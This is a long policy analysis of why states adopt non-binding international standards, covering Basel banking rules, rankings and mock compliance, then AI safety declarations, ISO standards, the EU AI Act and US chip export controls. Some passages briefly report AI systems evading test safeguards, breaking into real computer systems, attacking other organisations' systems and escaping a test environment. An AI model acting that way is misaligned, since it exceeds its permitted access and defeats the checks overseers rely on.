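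The reputation argument predicts this sequence. Ethiopia knew about the rules but ignored them for years, then adopted them when it wanted something from the people who value them. Ethiopia is only one case, though, and other pressures on it changed at about the same time, as it had also begun a large IMF loan programme in 2024.

The rules may fit Ethiopia poorly. In allAfrica's *Ethiopia's Banking Sector Transition to Basel II and III*, the lawyer Hassen Mama Muse points out that the directive recognises ratings from Standard & Poor's, Moody's and Fitch, which rate very few Ethiopian firms. Most business loans would therefore carry a high risk weight, giving banks a reason to buy government bonds instead. Many banks are also only now automating their basic records.

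### Rankings

Some organisations deliberately create reputational pressure by grading states against one another. *Politics by Number* (2015), by Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons, examined the US State Department's annual report on human trafficking. It found that countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime once the report covered them, and that countries on the report's watch list were also more likely to do so. Reputation may not be the whole cause, because American law allows the government to withhold some kinds of aid from countries with the worst grade. The finding is also about what governments wrote into law, so it is little guide to how many traffickers they caught.

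The World Bank's Ease of Doing Business ranking is a clearer case, since the Bank had no authority over business regulation and attached no formal penalty to a low rank. The ranking compared up to 190 economies by how easy their rules made it to start and run a firm. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) found that governments responded to being ranked in public, and that some reorganised their bureaucracies to improve their position. The study also included an experiment with American portfolio managers to test whether a country's rank could influence investors.

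India made the most visible effort to climb the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business ranking. Narendra Modi's government set a target of reaching the top 50, assigned several ministries to the task and began ranking India's own states. The country rose from 142nd in the 2015 edition to 63rd in the 2020 edition. But the Bank collected its Indian data only in Delhi and Mumbai, so India could climb without changing much for businesses elsewhere.

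In 2020 the Bank paused the ranking after finding irregularities in the data for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. Correct data would have put China 85th in the 2018 edition, not 78th. The law firm WilmerHale, which the Bank hired to investigate, attributed the altered Chinese data to pressure from the Bank's leadership while the Bank was seeking its members' support for a capital increase. The Bank abolished the ranking in September 2021.

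The scandal confirms that governments cared about their rank, since nobody would manipulate a number that had no influence. It also exposes a weakness in this kind of pressure. The more a ranking matters, the more states gain from influencing the people who compile it, and a body that depends on those states for money will find it hard to resist.

### Complying in appearance

A government can also improve its reputation without changing how it behaves. The political economist Andrew Walter studied this in East Asia in *When do governments implement voluntary codes and standards?* (2004) and in his book *Governing Finance* (2008). After the financial crisis of 1997–98, the IMF, the World Bank and the rich countries pressed the region's governments to adopt international standards for banking, accounting and company management. Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand formally adopted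 many of them, but regulators and firms often carried on much as before. Walter's term for this kind of paper compliance is "mock compliance".

Walter expects governments to adopt standards on paper without complying in practice when three conditions hold: compliance would be expensive for powerful domestic firms, open refusal would harm the government, and outsiders can't easily see what happens in practice. Disclosure rules in Malaysia and Thailand clearly met the first condition. Powerful families owned banks that lent heavily to the families' other companies, and they fought rules that would have revealed these loans.

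Bank capital meets the third condition better than its precise ratios suggest. A hypothetical bank with $90 million in capital and $1 billion in loans, all with a risk weight of 100%, reports a ratio of 9%, above the 8% minimum. Suppose borrowers will never repay $40 million of those loans. Writing them off would leave the bank with $50 million in capital against $960 million in loans, a ratio of 5.2%, but it can keep reporting 9% as long as the regulator lets it pretend that the loans are good. The law and the published ratio would both match the Basel text, and someone would have to examine the loan files to find the problem.

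Foreign investors, whom politicians most want to impress, can't do that. The Global Economic Governance Programme describes two ways the temptation arises. Politicians may want to look creditworthy while steering loans to their allies or to favoured industries. Or a regulator may want to help the country's big banks expand abroad, and to impress regulators in other countries, without exposing how little capital the smaller banks have.

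In the earlier example of faked adoption, a state that passes the law without applying it saves 6 on balance. Suppose it also gains 9 in reputation if outsiders believe that it complies, and nothing if they discover that it doesn't. Faking is then better for the state than complying as long as the chance of discovery is below 6/9, or about 67%. If the reputation is worth 18, the threshold falls to 33%. But if investors read only the law, the chance of discovery is close to zero, and a bigger reward leads to more laws but not more compliance.

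### Can paper rules become real?

Defenders of soft law reply that a rule on paper is a start. Once it exists, banks train staff and buy systems to meet it, regulators gain experience, and reformers have a text to cite. Pakistan is the best example in Jones's project. Its banks were slow to comply with Basel I and II at first, mainly because the small ones lacked the staff and skills. Naqvi judges that compliance has been largely substantive since the mid-2000s.

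That approach seems to have worked because banks that had paid for compliance and wanted to grow abroad had a reason to keep the rules in place, even when the regulator had lost enthusiasm. They also faced foreign supervisors, who can examine a bank itself as well as its country's laws. Where no influential group at home gains from enforcement, little may change over time.

China, which joined the Committee only in 2009, took a different route. Party factions that benefited from political control over lending opposed Basel I, and serious implementation began only after the Asian crisis had alarmed the leadership, according to the research that Jones and Zeitz review. Seeing what weak banks did to neighbouring countries changed the leaders' view of their own interest, which the model represents as a higher B. Basel I was available for them to use by then, but the standard itself had not changed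 their minds.

Other evidence is less encouraging. Japan, a founding member of the Basel Committee, allowed essentially insolvent banks to report acceptable capital ratios during its banking crisis, according to Muse in allAfrica. In French-speaking West Africa, a 2009 study found that the regional banking regulator lacked the power to make banks correct violations. The region had nevertheless adopted parts of Basel II or III by January 2019.

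Statistics on adoption can't settle the matter. Jones and Zeitz found that countries which had adopted some of Basel II went on to adopt more of Basel III, but that might mean either that they had begun to follow the rules in practice or that they were adopting more rules without enforcing them. Jones and Zeitz decline to draw conclusions about compliance from their survey data, which come from regulators themselves. To find out whether practice had changed, researchers would have to follow the same banks for years after a rule took effect and compare the losses the banks reported with the losses they eventually suffered.

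Ethiopia could provide such a test. Its banks began reporting under the new rules in the first quarter of 2026 and have until December 31 to comply in full. Many may well report 11% on time, but it will take longer to learn whether the central bank made them write off their bad loans first.

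## Which AI safety standards exist, and which states have taken them up?

Most international texts on AI safety are declarations that leave tests and limits to be set later. A government that wants to follow international practice therefore has less to copy than a bank regulator does. Regulators outside the Basel Committee can copy its 8% capital ratio straight into national law. A few technical standards cover how firms should manage AI risks, and a network of government institutes is working out how to test frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time.

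| Instrument | Who wrote it | Who can take it up | What it asks | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | OECD members | Members, and non-members that choose to adhere | Governments promote five values, including safety | Nobody grades compliance |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | UNESCO's members | All UNESCO members | Governments respect four broad values | UNESCO, together with the government it assesses |
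| Hiroshima AI Process | G7 | Countries in its Friends Group | Governments support principles and a code of conduct for developers | Developers report on themselves if they wish |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Finland and Norway | Leaders of any country | Leaders support testing, shared incident reports and a possible UN institution | Nobody |
| Paris Declaration | A group convened by France | Governments, companies and civil society groups | Disclosure, outside evaluation, shutdown mechanisms and early warnings | National authorities, by standards they choose |
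| ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 | A committee of national standards bodies | Any firm, or any government that cites them | Firms manage AI risks by a set procedure | Private auditors, for 42001 only |
| Joint tests by AI safety institutes | The institutes' network | Government-backed institutes | Institutes agree on methods and test models together | The institutes compare results |

### Principles that almost anyone can accept

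The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which has 38 mostly rich member countries, published its AI Principles in 2019. They set out five values, including "robustness, security and safety". *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), from K4DD, a British research programme on development, reports that the OECD's members and eight non-members had adopted its definition of AI by June 2025. A definition is the easiest part of a standard for an outsider to copy. It saves a ministry from drafting its own, and it doesn't change anyone's conduct until a legislature attaches a duty to it.

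More than 190 states have accepted the 2021 recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. K4DD calls UNESCO "unquestionably the most influential actor", largely for that reason. That seems too generous, because the recommendation covers topics from surveillance to the environment, and a government could accept all of it without requiring any testing of frontier models. UNESCO does assess how ready countries such as Mexico are to govern AI, but it does so with their governments' cooperation.

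The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, under Japan's presidency, and produced principles and a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Developers can answer an OECD questionnaire on how they apply the code, but nobody audits their answers. A Friends Group for countries that support the process followed in 2024. The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reported that the United Arab Emirates was invited that year to join 49 other countries in the group. Most members are therefore outside the G7. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said in November 2026 that the process served as a common foundation for AI governance and that Japan would urge countries to use it effectively, which suggests that some members have done little with it so far.

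### The call led by Finland and Norway

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a more pointed text at the United Nations on September 21, 2026. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) officially lists 22 signatories at the launch, made up of leaders from 20 countries, including both Finland's president and its prime minister, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. The countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The call remained open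 to other leaders.

The leaders called on companies to adopt safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, repeated this last request the same day, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

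Only a government can make a test mandatory, and none of the 20 signatories promised to do so. The call also doesn't specify which capabilities would trigger a meeting of states. Signing it requires no new action from a government, so a signature counts only as an endorsement.

### Who signed the Paris Declaration?

On November 9, 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron held a conference, partly by video, with about 50 political leaders, researchers and heads of AI companies. It ended with a declaration, but official sources give different lists of its signatories.

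The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains the declaration's full text and lists nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Macron's office named only six, omitting Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Risiken*. The Canadian prime minister's office named the same six, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026).

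The shorter list is almost certainly right. The nine countries on the Dutch page are France and the eight foreign countries whose leaders took part in the conference, so someone in The Hague may have copied the list of participants. Japan's government has also said that it did not join. Its chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, told reporters on November 10 that Japan was still considering its response and should not prejudge any particular approach, according to ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026). The UK government's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) records that the British prime minister joined the call and mentions no signature. Sierra Leone's position is less certain, since only the Dutch list includes it.

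The Canadian list also has ten companies, one more than the Dutch list: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil society organisations signed too. BetaKit noted that Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did the American and Chinese governments, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the conference.

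All of the six states except France had already signed the September call, so the two texts together had the support of 21 countries, going by the September list at its launch. In 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, an earlier statement on AI risk. The low number of signatures on the Paris text may partly reflect the guest list, since Macron gathered only eight foreign leaders and the text was open to more signatures afterwards. These counts therefore don't establish that support falls as commitments become more specific.

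### What the Paris signatories promised

The Paris Declaration is closer to a standard than the September call because it assigns tasks to particular groups. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks. They also commit to mechanisms that can shut down a model within their control, even during training or internal use, a promise specific enough for an outside engineer to test.

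Other promises are looser. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reported that developers would let qualified independent experts evaluate their systems. In the official text, they agree only to support such evaluations "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets one outside group test its models for a week could reasonably claim to have kept the promise. Developers also agree to comply strictly with rigorous safety standards, but national authorities decide which standards those are, so two signatory countries could recognise very different ones.

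Governments committed to less than the companies did. The clearest commitment they made themselves is to provide confidential channels through which employees and others can report systemic risks without retaliation. In the official text, policymakers only "recognize the need" for legal frameworks that clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, although ABC Color described this as a commitment to clarify liability.

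All the signatories agreed to work on a common framework for evaluating frontier models, focused on cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository for them. These publication commitments could help outsiders more than anything else in the text, because a regulator in Nairobi or Bratislava could compare two models without testing either, provided that the developers do not classify the results needed for the comparison as sensitive.

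### Standards that firms can follow

ISO writes its AI standards with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets standards for electrical technology, through a joint committee called SC 42. National standards institutes from 60 countries sit on the committee, each with one vote, according to K4DD.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation assigns responsibility for AI, assesses risks, keeps records and corrects mistakes. Private auditors can certify that a firm meets them. ISO/IEC 23894, published the same year, offers guidance on AI risk management and contains no requirements to certify. Neither standard limits a model's capabilities. Suppose a developer decides how much help its model may give with biological weapons, records its reasons and reviews the decision every year. An auditor could confirm that the developer followed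 its own procedure even if biologists thought the limit was far too high.

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) gives several reasons why SC 42 struggles to keep up with frontier AI. The committee waits for its members to propose work, and it typically revises a standard every five years, although it can start earlier. On that schedule, ISO/IEC 42001 would be due for revision around the end of 2028. ISO and IEC also charge for their standards, which is a small obstacle for regulators in poor countries. In 2024, most of the existing work still concerned terminology and AI in general, with little on testing frontier models.

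The paper compares three groups of countries that could write safety standards and rates them for speed, legitimacy and expertise. A group of ten like-minded countries and the EU scores high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy. The whole membership of SC 42 gets the opposite scores, and a group built around the United States and China falls in between, with high expertise. These ratings are judgements. If they are right, the group that could write a test for dangerous capabilities soonest would also have the weakest claim under trade law to be setting international standards, because the tuna-label ruling requires an international standardising body to be open to all WTO members.

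Much of the work on tests now takes place among national AI safety institutes, government bodies that evaluate advanced models. Their network, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, dropped the word "safety" when it was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), its members have tested AI agents together and, in February 2026, published their points of agreement on automated evaluations. The network's methods are not binding, but they could become the technical part of a future standard. The Paris signatories want the network to help make evaluation results comparable and available to countries in different regions.

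### From signing to law

States that have adopted a technical standard are much harder to count than signatures on a declaration, because a government may adopt a standard by citing it in an annex to a regulation that few people outside the industry read. A seat on SC 42 does not oblige a country to adopt its standards, so the figure of 60 is the number of countries that draft the standards, not the number that have adopted them.

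The eight non-members that adopted the OECD's definition are the best-counted group of outsiders, but the definition imposes no safety requirements. The United Arab Emirates may have gone further. The National wrote in an editorial that the country had adopted "key global governance and management frameworks" to align its practice on AI safety and risk management, but did not name the frameworks or say whether they were now law. The National also linked the country's commitments to its growing partnerships, including agreements with OpenAI in Abu Dhabi, and argued that they could reinforce human oversight of AI in government and health care. Adopting rules that foreign AI companies recognise could help a state attract those companies.

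Other governments have written their own rules. South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force in January 2026, Japan has an AI law and guidelines for business, and the EU has its AI Act. A national law counts as adoption of an international standard only to the extent that it follows one, so the Basel survey counted domestic rules separately.

Governments' stated reasons for endorsing AI safety texts are better documented, and the most common is protecting their own countries. The September call began from reports that AI systems had evaded test safeguards and broken into real computer systems. Takaichi told the Paris meeting that cyberattacks using AI were already an urgent problem for Japan. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, from 10 Downing Street, cited a recent attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits.

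However, a country without frontier developers gets little protection from a rule about how to build frontier models, because it has nobody to apply the rule to. Kenya could require developers to test models for biological risks before release, but that would not change what a laboratory in California does unless Kenya also kept its models out. In the model of adoption, B (the benefit a state gets whatever others do) is therefore close to zero for such rules. It is larger for rules on how hospitals, banks and ministries use AI, because the state can regulate these institutions directly. The lack of control over foreign developers may explain why so many leaders signed a call addressed largely to companies and other governments.

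A more practical reason for an outsider to adopt standards is to gain access to other countries' expertise. The September call included access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation for countries in all regions. Britain has since offered other countries the help of its AI Security Institute, which also plans to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. Even countries with strong institutes are pooling their work. Under an agreement described in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026), Britain and Canada will develop interoperable standards for AI security and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

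Adopting the British institute's methods would spare a regulator the work of inventing its own. The regulator would still need people who understand the results, and perhaps access to the models. For now, developers mostly decide who gets that access, and the Paris Declaration gives them a good deal of discretion.

### Do governments sign for the sake of reputation?

A government that signs a declaration can look responsible to voters, allies and companies while giving up almost nothing, because nobody will penalise it for doing nothing afterwards. K4DD observes that non-binding texts attract more participants for this reason. A long list of signatures is therefore weak evidence of how much governments value their reputation on AI, since even a tiny gain would be enough reason to sign.

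The Paris text placed an especially light burden on the governments that signed it. Most of the work falls on developers, and Bahrain, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway have no leading frontier developer. Canada's Cohere and France's Mistral signed the declaration themselves. The governments therefore imposed almost nothing on their own firms beyond what those firms had already accepted.

Canada also had a commercial reason to look like a careful host for AI. Before its latest budget, the government announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, Global News reported. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told the broadcaster that statements like the declaration signal the government's approach but cannot replace regulation. Martin-Bariteau did not object to the declaration's content, but said that it was unenforceable, that no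 regulators would follow it up, and that "it hasn't worked before".

Japan's refusal to sign may reveal more about reputation than the six signatures do. Takaichi told the meeting that Japan shared the goal of safe frontier AI, so Japan would have had no reason to refuse if signing had no drawbacks. Kihara said Japan declined because it did not want to commit itself to one approach too early. Japan also led the Hiroshima AI Process, and Takaichi used the Paris meeting to recommend it and to offer to host an AI summit soon. A government promoting its own approach may lose some standing by endorsing another.

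Supporters argue that declarations prepare the way for rules. The Paris signatories said they aimed to lay foundations, and they listed earlier texts they were building on, including the Hiroshima process, the safety commitments that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024, and the September call. Over three years, governments have moved from expressing shared concern to making specific promises about shutdown mechanisms and incident reports. But AI systems also began to cause serious incidents in that time, and governments might have made these promises without the earlier declarations. Few firms or officials yet have an investment in AI declarations to defend, as Pakistan's banks had in the Basel rules.

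AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, thinks the September call could do harm by wasting time. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He wanted the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws, and argued that prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions would soon end the irresponsible conduct. That may be good advice for the EU and the United States, but it offers less to countries like Kenya or Moldova, whose courts have little power over American developers. For them, a joint call may be one of the few ways to press for stricter rules.

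The whistleblower promise could provide an early test of the two positions, because anyone can read the law to see whether each of the six governments has created a protected channel for AI employees. If most have done so by the end of 2027, adoption will at least have followed the declaration, although someone would still have to check whether employees use the channels and keep their jobs.

### Grading countries on AI governance

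In November 2026 the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led organisation, published the assessment by Zeng Yi, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and their colleagues. Zeng works at Renmin University of China and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Ó hÉigeartaigh at the University of Cambridge. The assessment grades 24 countries on 22 indicators in six areas, using public information up to August 31, 2026. A grade of S or A, the top two tiers, means that a country has "relatively stable arrangements" for what was graded.

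| Area | Grades in the top two tiers | Most common arrangement | Least common arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Setting and updating standards (16 of 24 countries) | Resources and capacity to implement (7) |
| Monitoring, warning and response | 44% | Identifying and monitoring risks (16) | Registering AI systems and auditing their activity (6) |
| International coordination and capacity building | 41% | Taking part in international bodies (14) | Cross-border warnings and joint exercises (7) |
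| Verification and compliance | 36% | Disclosure and transparency reports (10) | Reporting incidents and near misses (6) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Safety research and risk modelling (11) | Risk mitigation and control over deployment (5) |
| Accountability and supply chains | 27% | Responsibility for AI agents (about 8) | Governance of data, supply chains and open-source models (5) |

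The pattern resembles FATF's results. More than twice as many countries can set standards as have the resources and organisation to carry them out, and twice as many take part in international bodies as have arrangements for warning one another of risks. The true position may be worse than the table shows, because assessors who rely on public documents, rather than visiting the country as FATF's do, can't easily tell whether an incident-reporting system described online works in practice.

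Thirteen of the 24 countries were high-income, and these did better overall. Only three were lower-middle- or low-income, which is too few to say much about poor states in general.

Grades like these have sometimes changed policy elsewhere. The World Bank's Ease of Doing Business ranking gave India's government a single number to improve and a target that voters could understand. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh tell readers not to treat the assessment as a ranking, and they list countries alphabetically within income groups. This is fair to countries with few resources, but it also spares ministers the embarrassment of a low rank.

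The tiers would influence governments only if someone whose opinion matters to them used the grades. A cloud company might consult the grades before choosing where to build, or a safety institute might share sensitive results only with countries that score well on handling incidents. Governments could hope that investors read the World Bank's ranking, but they have much less reason to expect investors to read an assessment in its first year.

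They would also have to trust the people who award the grades. The report's writing group consists of staff from Chinese institutions and the conference, and its contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, as well as the British Standards Institution. This gives a government with a poor grade an easy excuse to ignore it, although it isn't evidence of bias. If the grades did start to matter, the assessors would face the pressure that led to altered data at the World Bank, and a country could try to improve its grade by publishing documents instead of hiring inspectors. An assessor could make that harder by checking something that can't be faked by publishing a document, such as how many incidents a national reporting system received in the past year and what the regulator did about them.

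The conference plans to publish a report every year. If the next edition keeps the same indicators, it could show whether incident reporting has spread beyond six countries since the Paris signatories promised to improve it. An increase in reporting only among the signatories would suggest that the declaration had some effect, but an increase everywhere might mean that more incidents had occurred.

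## Does access to AI markets, chips and models reward adoption?

A country's AI developers may want to sell models abroad, and its firms and ministries almost certainly want to buy foreign chips, computing power and models. This gives the government a reason to adopt a safety standard only if the foreign buyer or supplier considers the country's own rules. The American aviation regulator does so when it rates a country, as does the European Commission when it decides whether a country's data protection is adequate. In AI, however, the EU checks developers without considering how their home countries regulate them. The United States does consider other governments before it allows chip exports, but it looks mainly at their export controls.

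### What the EU requires of foreign developers

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this includes offering the model as a download, through a cloud service or inside an app. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images or video. Its developer must document how it works, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

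More duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. Their developers must notify the Commission, test the models for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and guard against theft. Free open-source models are exempt from some of the basic duties, but not if they carry systemic risk.

A developer can show that it complies with the EU AI Act by following a voluntary code with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies as signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that Meta refused to sign because it thought the code restricted innovation. The Chinese developers Alibaba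 and DeepSeek are not on the list either. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek must still obey the Act if they offer models in Europe.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It sent its first formal questions later that month. It asked developers of the most advanced models about security and outside evaluation, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It also sent questions to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data, one of the EU AI Act's simplest requirements.

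None of these duties depends on the law in the developer's home country. If Canada copied the Act word for word, Cohere would still need a European representative and have to answer the Commission's questions. An adequacy decision, by contrast, saves every firm in the approved country some paperwork. The AI Act therefore gives foreign developers a strong reason to comply but their governments hardly any reason to legislate. The California effect could still occur if a developer lobbied for the same rules at home, but few countries have a developer in that position.

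### Postponed rules and missing standards

The EU delayed its rules on high-risk uses of AI through an amendment that came into force in July 2026, but kept the original dates for general-purpose models. The main dates below come from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
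| August 2, 2026 | Fines for those developers, and most of the Act's other rules |
| December 2, 2026 | New bans, including one on systems that make sexual images of people without their consent |
| December 2, 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing |
| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices and toys |

A lack of technical standards was one reason for the delay. In 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards organisations to write them, but the organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models and pointed developers to the code of practice instead.

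A government can copy the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses today, but it cannot yet copy the test that a hiring system must pass, because the Europeans have not finished writing it. This weakens one of Bradford's explanations for the spread of EU law, that it gives other governments a detailed text to copy.

### Which countries have copied the Act?

South Korea's law is among the most similar to the EU's AI Act. Its parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, a few months after the EU published its own law. The Korean law also places extra duties on AI in sensitive areas such as health care and hiring, and requires large foreign providers to appoint a local representative. But the maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, which is negligible for a large developer. Brazil's Senate also approved a risk-based bill in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house. Vietnam passed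 a law in December 2025 that also sorts AI systems by risk. Japan declined to follow the European approach, and its 2025 law promotes AI without setting any fines.

Access to the European market doesn't explain these choices well. South Korea and Japan both sell a great deal of technology to Europe, yet they chose differently. Brazil and Vietnam have no leading frontier developer with European sales to protect. The timing also fits poorly, because South Korea's law took effect in January 2026, almost two years before the EU's rules on high-risk uses will take effect, so Korean firms had to adjust to their own government's rules first.

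A simpler explanation is that these governments wanted to regulate how their own hospitals, banks and employers use AI, and borrowed the EU's categories to save some drafting. Four countries are too few to test this.

The California effect may have had more influence in the United States. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) notes that California and New York require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. Several of those developers had already agreed to similar duties under the EU's code, which may have made them less hostile to the state laws. However, California is home to most of the leading American developers and had its own reasons to regulate them.

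### One model for every market?

The European rules could still protect people elsewhere if developers sell the same model everywhere. The most expensive parts of compliance probably do have this effect, because a developer trains a frontier model once, at great cost, and would save little by skipping the safety tests for customers in Brazil after running them for customers in Germany. A summary of the training data, once public, is available to everyone.

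Developers can vary features and filters by country more easily. In 2024, for example, Meta released versions of its Llama 3.2 model that could interpret images, under a licence that gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU. A developer can also sell the same model everywhere and not comply with local rules, as the Commission suspects of the 30 or so companies without training-data summaries. Frontier models will therefore most likely be the same everywhere and go through the same safety tests, but what users can do with them will differ by region.

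The EU is also claiming some authority over models that are not yet on sale. In autumn 2026 the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had attacked other organisations' systems. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official as saying that the Act does not apply during testing unless a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with the AI company Hugging Face. The developers may challenge that reading in court. If it survives, people outside Europe will benefit from more careful testing even if their own governments adopt no standards, so those governments will have less reason to adopt any.

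### Who controls the supply of chips

Most states buy AI rather than sell it, and the supply of advanced chips depends on very few companies. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that developers use to train frontier models. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make.

American export rules cover some chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so the United States can restrict chips that never enter the country. The rules still apply if a manufacturer in another country builds such a chip into a server, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). For advanced chips, the United States can therefore bring s, the share of dealings with enforcing states, close to 1 almost by itself. It could reward states for adopting a safety standard by making adoption a condition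 of supply, and it would not need a coalition to do so.

The Biden administration moved some way towards this in January 2025 with its AI Diffusion Rule, which aimed to give chips and advanced models to destinations that accepted "certain safety and security mitigations", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. The rule put 18 countries in a top tier and limited how many chips some data-centre operators could install in each of the others. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains that the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Nobody therefore learned how governments would have responded.

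### What Washington asks for now

The US Commerce Department formally repealed the Diffusion Rule in November 2026 and replaced it with narrower controls. Chinese companies that could not import the best chips had been renting them in other countries. In ChinaTalk's January 2025 podcast *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for Chinese companies. Meta's data centres worldwide had used about as much at the start of 2024.

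Under the new rule, exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that gives companies from China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This is small for frontier AI. If each chip ran at 40% of its peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second, 750 chips would need just over a year to perform 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

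The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. American officials will consider how effective each country's export controls are and how well its government cooperates with American enforcement. The assessment resembles an aviation rating, but the department is judging whether chips might reach China, so a government that requires no safety testing could still do well.

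The pressure may already be achieving its aim. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that the country's data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. The Vanguard USA gives no reason for the requirement, and Malaysia might want the figures for its own planning. But a register of who holds advanced chips would help American enforcement, and the rule allows Washington to respond with import restrictions when a country tolerates evasion.

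China has also received conditional access. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for certain chips going to China, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Under two of the conditions in the Federal Register, shipments of a chip to China and Macau must not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers, and the buyer must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. These conditions protect American supply and limit who can use the chips, but a buyer could meet both without testing the models it trained on them.

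### The San Francisco Declaration

On November 15, 2026, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. All ten belong to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains that began in December 2025. Anews reported that Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week.

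The signatories of the declaration in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) agree to protect sensitive technology whose theft or misuse could threaten them, and the infrastructure behind AI, such as ports, power supplies and communications networks. They also resolve to set up working groups, and a proposed group on security and resilience could in principle address model safety. But the declaration does not ask any government to require testing, incident reports or limits on what a model can do.

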